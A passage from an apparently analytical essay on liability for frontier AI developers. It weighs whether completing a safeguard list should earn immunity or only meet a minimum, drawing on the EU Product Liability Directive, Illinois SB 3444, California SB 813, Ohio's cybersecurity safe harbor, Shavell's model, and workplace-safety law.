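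The directive does include a narrow defense of legal compliance. A manufacturer avoids liability if the defect is *due to* the product's compliance with legal requirements. For example, the defense would protect a developer if thieves broke in through a flaw in an encryption method that the law required it to use. It would not protect the developer in the stolen-weights example, because no law required that developer to leave the backup service open. The code of practice is also voluntary, so its measures would be hard to describe as legal requirements.

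Another defense protects a manufacturer if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The engineer's memo would defeat this defense.

The victims would still have trouble fitting a theft into product liability law. If the thieves took an unreleased model, the developer could raise the defense that it had not put the product on the market. If customers were already using the model, the developer could argue that its storage had failed, not its product. The victims could reply that the directive makes cybersecurity part of a product's safety, and that a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act contributes to the damage. Courts have not yet had the chance to decide which view is right.

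A court might also decide that Article 55's cybersecurity duty is not the kind of product safety requirement that triggers the presumption. The directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the hospital in the earlier cyberattack example could not use it to recover its own losses.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had breached certain duties of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach influenced what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it withdrew it later that year.

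Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's law. In Germany, for example, someone who breaches a law intended to protect another person must compensate that person for the damage. A German court would have to decide whether Article 55 protects individuals or only the public in general. A California judge would face a very similar question under section 669.

### Do lists help juries or lower their expectations?

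Few jurors know how a company should protect model weights. Justice Traynor pointed out that when a court has no statutory standard to adopt, the jury has to decide what conduct was reasonable as well as what happened. A list could make the jury's decision about reasonable conduct less of a guess. If recognized standards call for developers to review every outside service that can reach the weights, the victims' lawyer can show jurors that provision. This is much of the appeal of the argument in *Catastrophic Liability*.

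According to Lawfare, courts already draw on such sources in negligence cases and often treat the breach of a protective statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A clear list would make breaches easier to prove, which would help people harmed by developers that did not complete it.

A list may also persuade jurors that a developer which did complete it must have been careful. Berman & Simmons' *Proving Negligence In the Face of a Defendant's Compliance with Government Regulations*, written by lawyers for injured people, warns that jurors give compliance significant weight. They may assume that the officials who wrote a standard know more than they or the victim's expert do. Those lawyers have an interest in keeping such evidence out of court, but the effect is plausible. A juror who hears that a developer met all 25 of the EU code's security objectives may wonder what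 else it could have done.

The firm suggests asking the judge to exclude the evidence if the standard concerns a different danger. Its example is a ladder standard that focuses on the strength of one part of the ladder, which reveals little about an accident with another cause. The same objection would work against a developer that answered a claim about stolen model weights by listing its tests for biological-weapons risks.

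Compliance can also end a case before a jury hears it. Primerus, a network of law firms, cites a 2015 decision in which a federal court in Virginia ruled for the defendant without a trial because the defendant had complied with an industry standard. Completing a list may therefore give more protection in practice than one would expect from the formal rule that compliance is only evidence.

How far a list lowers jurors' expectations should depend on what it requires. An average developer could look careful when measured against a short list of easy measures but careless against a demanding one. SB 53's ten topics don't specify how strong any protection should be, so jurors might compare the developer's framework with those of its rivals. If every framework were weak, that comparison would favor the developer, and the victims would need *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that the whole industry had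 fallen behind.

A judge can reduce the problem by telling jurors plainly that the list is a minimum. The model jury instructions planned in early drafts of SB 1047 could have done this, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee said they were meant for lawsuits by injured people.

### What would the victims still have to prove?

Even if the jury agrees that the developer should have closed the backup route, the victims must prove that this would have prevented their injuries. The owner of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* lost on this point partly because its own employee, the master of the *Montrose*, testified that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast like the one he missed. The victims are unlikely to get similar testimony from whoever stole the weights that closing the backup route would have made them give up.

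Suppose experts agree that in 60% of cases the thieves would have found another way in. Closing the route would still have been worthwhile, because it would have prevented the other 40% of thefts. On the memo's figures, that would have avoided $400,000 of expected harm a year at a cost of $300,000. But the victims must usually show that closing the route would more likely than not have prevented their injuries. A 40% chance is too low, so they could prove that the developer was careless and still receive no compensation.

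Plaintiffs would also have to connect the stolen model to the weapon. The attackers might have used several models, or found the key instructions in a textbook. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to make a model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, traceable to the model. That would have helped with models running on a developer's own servers, where the developer can keep records, but much less with a stolen copy on the thieves' computers.

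The thieves' own responsibility could also weaken the claim, because courts sometimes hold that a criminal's deliberate act breaks the connection between an earlier mistake and the harm. They are less willing to do so when the precaution was meant to guard against that crime. The memo's prediction of both the theft and the attack therefore helps the victims, but the developer could still argue that it owed no duty to strangers whom a criminal might hurt months later with a stolen file.

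Negligence per se would not remove these obstacles. A plaintiff in California has to show a substantial probability that the violation caused the injury before the defendant has to disprove it. The EU's Product Liability Directive helps victims more. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the victim shows they are likely. A victim who could show only a 40% chance that better security would have stopped the thieves might still fail.

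## Should completing the list earn immunity or only meet a minimum?

Completing the list should usually only meet a minimum. If it earned immunity, a developer rich enough to pay for a disaster would lose its financial reason to take worthwhile precautions that the list left out. The case for immunity is stronger if courts often misjudge safety work, or if fear of lawsuits keeps useful models off the market. Legislators in Illinois and California have recently considered such immunity, and Ohio has offered something similar for cybersecurity since 2018.

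### The Illinois immunity bill

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly on February 4, 2026. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" caused by its frontier model if it met three conditions. It must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model. And it must have published a report at release summarizing its safety assessments and how it had dealt with the risks found.

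A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Smaller disasters stayed under ordinary negligence law, so a careless developer whose model helped someone make a chemical weapon could have owed compensation to every victim if the weapon seriously injured 99 people, but to none of them if it seriously injured 100.

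The protocol had to summarize seven things:

1. how the developer tests for reasonably foreseeable critical harms
2. its thresholds for critical risk, and what it may do when a model reaches them
3. its mitigations, and how it assesses whether they work
4. whether and how it uses third parties to assess risks or mitigations
5. its cybersecurity practices, including how it protects unreleased weights
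6. how it will monitor the models it deploys for critical harm, and respond
7. how it decides that a model's new risks call for further assessment.

This is a list of topics much like SB 53's. The summary only had to be "high-level", and the bill set no minimum standard for testing or security. A developer could skip the new protocol and report if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

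The requirement to follow the protocol also had a gap, because it applied "prior to the release" of the model. Read literally, the bill would still have protected a developer that promised to monitor customer accounts, released its model, and stopped monitoring a month later.

Victims could have defeated the immunity by proving recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. In the stolen-weights example, managers left a route to the weights open despite an engineer's memo, and the theft led to 200 injuries. If the developer had already released that model with all the required documents, the victims could have argued that the managers' decision was reckless. But without the memo, the same open route would have looked merely careless and the victims would have had no claim, so the immunity would have rewarded the developer for not knowing about its own weaknesses.

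The bill also let a developer with a similar protocol qualify by agreeing to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for the code of practice, or by signing an agreement to let a federal agency evaluate its models. That agreement did not have to prevent the developer from releasing a model that did badly. A separate section deemed a developer compliant if it met another state's substantially similar framework. A developer might therefore have claimed immunity in Illinois for work that would not give it immunity from negligence claims in California or the EU.

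### OpenAI's support and its critics

OpenAI backed the bill. Its spokesperson argued that such measures reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". She added that state laws could be effective if they moved towards harmony with a federal system (PPC Land, 2026).

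These are arguments for giving developers the same duties everywhere. States can do that without granting immunity, as California, New York and Illinois have largely done by adopting the same ten topics. SB 3444 would also have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, and developers would then have lost their immunity unless federal law provided its own.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstates the immunity, which still allowed lawsuits over smaller harms and reckless conduct. But the objection fits Anthropic's position on SB 1047, when it wanted liability after a catastrophe to replace much of the need for prescriptive rules. A law with neither demanding rules nor liability would give developers little reason to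 be careful. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, an Illinois bill that required public safety and child protection plans and created an incident reporting system.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, objected that SB 3444 would give developers "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that the law typically holds people liable for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. A company that uses explosives, for example, can owe compensation for the damage even if it was careful. Courts have not settled whether frontier AI belongs in that category. If it does, the bill would have made developers liable only for recklessness or intent, when they would otherwise have been liable even without negligence.

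Cunningham himself wrote in April that it was "highly unlikely" the final version would include sweeping liability relief, according to a Politico report that PPC Land quotes. The Illinois General Assembly's record for *SB3444* (2026) lists no vote on the bill before the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026.

Illinois enacted SB 315 instead. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes it as modeled on the California and New York laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it even though it requires audits and leaves negligence claims in place, so OpenAI was evidently willing to accept a list of required safeguards without immunity.

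### How California's SB 813 lost its liability protection

California's SB 813 originally offered broader protection than SB 3444. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025 with backing from Fathom, an organization that hoped to become one of the certifiers the bill would create. His office presented it as a voluntary scheme under which developers that met independent panels' safety standards would be eligible for legal protections.

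The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) examined the March 2025 version of the bill. Under it, the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers based on their plans for checking that developers took "heightened care". If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been an *affirmative defense*, which defeats a claim even if the defendant was careless. The defense would have covered harm of any size, except in cases of intentional misconduct, and protected companies that used the model as well as its developer.

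The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and sends the vehicles out anyway. Under SB 813, if one of them killed a pedestrian, the victim's family couldn't hold the company or the developer liable. The committee warned that the bill would create a "check-the-box" approach to safety. It said SB 1047 would have set a floor, while SB 813 set a ceiling by asking developers to do just enough to keep their certificates. Certifiers competing for customers would also have a reason to lower their standards.

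Supporters could answer that private experts can update a standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute. If certifiers demanded heightened care and kept their tests current, they would leave few worthwhile precautions off their lists. But the Attorney General could not modify a certifier's plan and had few ways to find out whether the certifier was following it. Even if the Attorney General revoked a certifier's designation after a disaster, the victims would still have had no compensation.

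The protection did not win the industry's support. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" lacked objective criteria and that the bill excluded companies from the certifying bodies. Lawyers for injured consumers also opposed it, arguing that courts could already consider whether a company had met a good standard, and that victims should not lose their rights if the standard was poor.

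McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) says an injured person could overcome it by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". An expert's testimony that the developer should have monitored its customers' accounts might have been enough, so the presumption would have given developers little extra protection.

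The bill stalled in 2025. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said a refined version would change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). By January 2026, the summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) described a new state commission and independent verifiers but no protection from lawsuits. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". The objection was reasonable, since developers would have to pay for verification and might gain only some credibility with customers.

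The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) records a July amendment that partly answered this question by letting courts consider an audit without treating it as decisive. At that stage, the bill would also have created two levels of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that substantially exceeded it. The final text dropped both levels and the commission.

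Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set up procedures and criteria for designating independent verifiers. Developers don't have to hire one. Failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit "has been performed" under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

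SB 1047 used almost the same words for the four considerations that courts would have weighed. SB 813 refers to performing an audit, not passing one, so a victim could presumably use a bad report as evidence too. The enacted version treats the audit as evidence of care, as most American courts already treat compliance with a safety standard.

### Ohio's cybersecurity safe harbor

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect on November 2, 2018, gives businesses an affirmative defense against tort claims, such as negligence, alleging that inadequate security led to a data breach. To qualify, a business needs a cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to one of ten recognized frameworks, according to *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis of the act. The act doesn't require any business to have such a program. Jones Day's *Ohio Adopts Safe Harbor for Businesses* (2018) contrasts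 this incentive with the more punitive approach of states such as California.

The Ohio act is harder to satisfy by ticking boxes than SB 3444 would have been. *Section 1354.02* of the Ohio Revised Code requires the program's scale to suit the business's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its information and the cost of security tools. A court may therefore expect more from a hospital group than from a small shop, even if both use the same framework. The Ohio State Bar Association stresses that the business must prove it meets every requirement. This makes the defense less certain, because a business may learn only in court whether its program was good enough.

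The defense is also narrow. Dickinson Wright's *An Ounce of Prevention is Worth a Pound of Cure* (2018) explains that the defense does not apply to claims for breach of contract or violation of a statute, and covers only claims brought under Ohio law or in Ohio courts. A retailer with customers across the country could qualify in Ohio and still face lawsuits elsewhere.

No published study appears to show whether Ohio's act reduced data breaches. Researchers could compare breaches at Ohio businesses with those at similar businesses in neighboring states, before and after 2018. But they would need to know which businesses had adopted a qualifying program because of the act, and many breaches go undiscovered. Ohio's experience is therefore little help in predicting whether an AI safe harbor would make models safer.

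Ohio's legislators could also rely on established security frameworks, and breaches were common enough that insurers had some experience with them. SB 3444 would have granted immunity only for the largest disasters, where the list of safeguards is least tested and victims have the most to lose.

### Shavell's argument for using both

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made the best-known argument for combining required safeguards with liability in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). Regulators don't know enough about each firm to choose the right precautions for all of them, so some firms should do more than the rules require. Liability gives firms a reason to use what they know about their own risks. But liability works badly if a firm can't pay for all the harm it might cause, or if victims might not sue. Shavell showed that using both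 is generally better than using either alone. The regulator can then set a lower minimum than it would need without lawsuits, because liability gives firms a reason to exceed it.

Firms in Shavell's model differ in how dangerous they are, but an invented example in which they differ in wealth shows the same mechanism. Suppose a disaster would cause $10 billion of harm, and a developer that takes no care has a 1% risk of causing one each year. The measures on a safeguard list cost $12 million a year and reduce the risk to 0.5%. Adding some unlisted measures brings the total cost to $22 million a year and reduces the risk to 0.3%.

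One developer has assets of $2 billion and the other has $8 billion. Each has to pay for any disaster it causes, up to the value of its assets. The table shows the yearly cost of care plus the expected payment, which is the risk multiplied by the most the developer could pay.

| Yearly cost, in $ million | No care | Listed measures | Extra measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer developer | 0 + 20 = 20 | 12 + 10 = 22 | 22 + 6 = 28 |
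| Richer developer | 0 + 80 = 80 | 12 + 40 = 52 | 22 + 24 = 46 |
| Society, counting all the harm | 0 + 100 = 100 | 12 + 50 = 62 | 22 + 30 = 52 |

Society would do best if both developers took the extra measures. Under liability alone, only the richer one would. The poorer one would do nothing, because it would lose at most $2 billion in a disaster that costs everyone else far more.

If the law makes the list compulsory and keeps liability, the poorer developer can no longer do nothing. It takes the listed measures, which cost it $22 million in total, compared with $28 million for the extra ones. The richer developer still saves $6 million by going beyond the list.

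If the law instead grants immunity for completing the list, both developers can stop there and pay $12 million. The extra measures would cost another $10 million and save them nothing. The poorer developer is no less careful than under the compulsory list with liability, but the richer one now runs a 0.5% risk instead of 0.3%.

| Legal rule | Poorer developer | Richer developer | Combined yearly cost to society |
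|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | No care | Extra measures | $152 million |
| Compulsory list with liability | Listed measures | Extra measures | $114 million |
| Immunity for completing the list | Listed measures | Listed measures | $124 million |

Immunity does better than liability alone in this example, because it gives the poorer developer a reason to complete the list. If both developers had $8 billion, liability alone would do better, at $104 million. The compulsory list with liability does at least as well as either alternative in both cases. Under that rule, the richer developer's victims would also receive $8 billion after a disaster, compared with nothing under immunity.

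These sums are for a rule under which a developer pays for a disaster even if it was careful. Suppose instead that it pays only if it was negligent, and that courts treat the extra measures as reasonable care. The richer developer would still take those measures, paying $22 million for them and expecting no liability. The poorer developer would do nothing unless the list were compulsory. If it were, stopping at the list and taking the extra measures would each cost the poorer developer $22 million, so it would have no financial reason to prefer either.

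### When immunity does better

Different figures can make immunity the better rule. Suppose the extra measures bring the total cost of care to $40 million. Including expected harm, society's total cost is then $70 million with the extra measures and $62 million with only the listed ones. If a court would mistakenly find that a reasonable developer takes the extra measures, the richer developer can spend $40 million and avoid liability, or stop at the list and expect to pay $52 million in total. It spends the $40 million, and society loses $8 million a year. Immunity for completing the list would prevent this loss.

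Liability can also keep a useful product off the market. With the original figures, the richer developer's cheapest option under a compulsory list with liability costs $46 million, so it would not release a model that earned $45 million a year before safety and liability costs. If users would have gained another $200 million, society loses a net benefit of $193 million a year after the cost of the extra measures and the remaining harm. Under immunity, the developer pays $12 million and releases the model, leaving society $183 million better off. This is the best economic argument for something like SB 3444, though the same immunity would protect a model that should have stayed off the market. If users gained only $10 million, for example, the release would leave society $7 million worse off.

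Random mistakes by courts weaken the case for liability in another way. The extra measures cost $10 million more than the list and reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points, so a developer takes them only if it expects a disaster to cost it more than $5 billion. If victims win half the time however careful the developer was, the richer developer expects to pay only $4 billion, so it stops at the list with or without immunity. Removing liability would then save legal costs without making the developer less careful, but victims who would have won would lose their compensation.

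The case for immunity depends most on the listed measures continuing to work. Suppose attackers learn to get around them, so that the list reduces the risk only to 0.9%, while the extra measures still reduce it to 0.3%. With immunity, both developers keep spending $12 million on the list, and the total cost to society for each is $102 million, more than if they did nothing. With liability, the richer developer keeps taking the extra measures.

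Optional immunity also creates pressure for an easy list, because meeting the conditions has to be cheap enough to attract the developers with the least to lose. If the legislature made the extra measures a condition of immunity, they would cost $22 million, and the poorer developer would decline because doing nothing costs it only $20 million. A compulsory list avoids that pressure because developers can't decline it.

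Treating the list as a minimum probably suits frontier AI better than granting immunity for completing it. Safety methods change quickly, and nobody has shown that completing any current list leaves only a small risk. It is reasonable to worry that courts will make mistakes, since they have little experience with frontier models, but that is at least as good a reason to seek better evidence and clearer jury instructions as to remove courts from the process.

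### How American workplace law combines the two

American workplace safety law allows a list of specific requirements to partly displace a general duty. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to follow specific standards, such as limits on exposure to particular chemicals, and its general duty clause requires them to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

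Under federal regulations, an employer that follows a specific standard is also considered to have met the general duty, but only for the condition or practice the standard covers. If a standard specifies how a factory must guard a saw, an inspector normally can't use the general duty to demand a different guard, but can still use it against a serious danger that no standard addresses.

In *UAW v. General Dynamics* (1987), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit added an exception. Employees worked with a hazardous solvent inside army tanks, and the company argued that the general duty did not apply because specific standards already covered the hazard. The court disagreed and held that an employer that knows a standard is inadequate to protect its workers from the hazard must do more than the standard requires.

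Applied to frontier AI, this approach would treat each required safeguard separately. If a law required a particular test for help with biological weapons, a developer that ran it would normally have done enough on that subject. But if the developer's own scientists had shown that the test missed obvious dangers, it would have to do more. Running the test would also not excuse a failure to monitor customers for hacking, which is a different danger. SB 3444 would have protected the developer from negligence claims over both failures, provided the harm was large enough and the developer was not reckless.

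The exception depends on what the employer knows, so it could give managers a reason not to ask whether the standard is good enough. SB 1047's annual statement would have reduced that problem by requiring developers to assess whether their protocols might be insufficient.

The general duty clause governs what the safety agency can require, while a separate provision of the 1970 act preserves existing law on liability for workplace injuries. Workers' compensation schemes usually pay injured employees without proof of fault and prevent most lawsuits against their employers. Someone injured by a frontier model has no comparable scheme, so giving developers immunity from negligence claims would take more from that person than a similar rule would take from most injured workers.

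### Britain's approved codes

British workplace safety law ties its lists of measures to a general duty but does not make the measures compulsory. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator, HSE, can approve codes of practice that describe how to comply with this duty and with more detailed regulations.

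An employer can depart from an approved code without committing an offense. But if the state prosecutes it for breaching the underlying duty and proves that it didn't follow the relevant part of the code, the court will convict unless the employer shows that it met the duty in some other way. HSE tells employers that following a code is enough on the specific matters the code covers.

The British and American systems therefore give broadly similar treatment to an employer that follows the list, but they differ when an employer replaces a listed measure with something better. An American employer that departs from a binding standard has usually broken the law unless it had permission, while a British employer can defend its alternative in court.

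The British approach suits frontier AI because safeguards are still changing. It would let a developer replace an outdated test without waiting for the legislature to amend the list. The developer would have to prove that its replacement worked, which seems fair because it designed the replacement and has the evidence. The EU code's equivalence clause for security measures is much like this, although the developer justifies its choice to the AI Office instead of a criminal court.

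### Designs between immunity and a minimum

A legislature that wants to reward developers for completing the list can give them some protection without full immunity. For example, it could create a stronger rebuttable presumption than the one in SB 813, requiring victims of a certified developer to prove negligence by "clear and convincing" evidence rather than the usual, lower standard of more likely than not.

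In the numerical example, the richer developer takes the extra measures only if it expects to pay more than $5 billion after a disaster. Because it has $8 billion at stake, victims must have more than a 62.5% chance of winning. If the presumption lowers their chance to 70%, the developer still goes beyond the list, but at 50% it stops at the list, as it would with complete immunity. A legislature can't know these chances precisely, so it should be cautious about making the presumption strong.

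The law could also cap how much a developer has to pay. A cap of $6 billion would make a developer's worst loss more predictable. The richer developer would still take the extra measures, because its expected costs would be $40 million with them and $42 million with only the listed ones. A cap below $5 billion would remove the incentive to take them.

Requiring an audit before granting protection from lawsuits would stop developers from earning it by filling in the forms without doing the work. SB 3444 had no such requirement. The audits in Illinois's SB 315 could provide evidence that the work was done, but a developer with a weak framework can pass them. An audit that earned protection would also need to examine whether the safeguards were strong enough, and the auditor would need to stay independent of a client with a great deal of money at stake.

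Protection could also expire. Under the 2025 versions of SB 813, a certifier's designation ended after three years unless the certifier obtained another. Its plan had to say how long certificates lasted and which model updates required recertification. The Attorney General could revoke the designation if technology made the certifier's methods obsolete. Expiry makes someone reconsider an outdated list, but three years is a long time in frontier AI. A model-specific certificate that lasted six months, or until the developer substantially changed the model, would carry less risk.

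Between renewals, a certified developer could still discover a danger and do nothing about it. An exception like the one in *General Dynamics* would address this by ending the protection for any danger the developer knew its certified safeguards did not control. To discourage developers from staying ignorant, the law could extend the exception to dangers they would have discovered through a reasonable investigation. Extending the exception would bring back some of the uncertainty that developers want immunity to remove, because a court would have to decide what a reasonable investigation involved.

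None of these forms of protection gives the poorer developer a reason to go beyond the list, because it can't lose more than $2 billion. Compulsory insurance might give it one. According to PPC Land, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Politico that requiring AI companies to carry insurance would be a decent step and would encourage insurers to work out the risks. If the poorer developer had to buy $8 billion of cover, and its insurer based the premium on the care it took, it would face roughly the same costs as the richer developer and choose the extra measures.

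The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, led to shared insurance pools that paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Weil warns against copying only the financial part of that system for AI, because scientists know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents but have no such agreement about AI. The same uncertainty would make it hard for insurers to set premiums. If an insurer couldn't tell a careful developer from a careless one and charged both $40 million a year, a developer would have no financial reason to go beyond the required list, because extra safeguards would not lower its premium.
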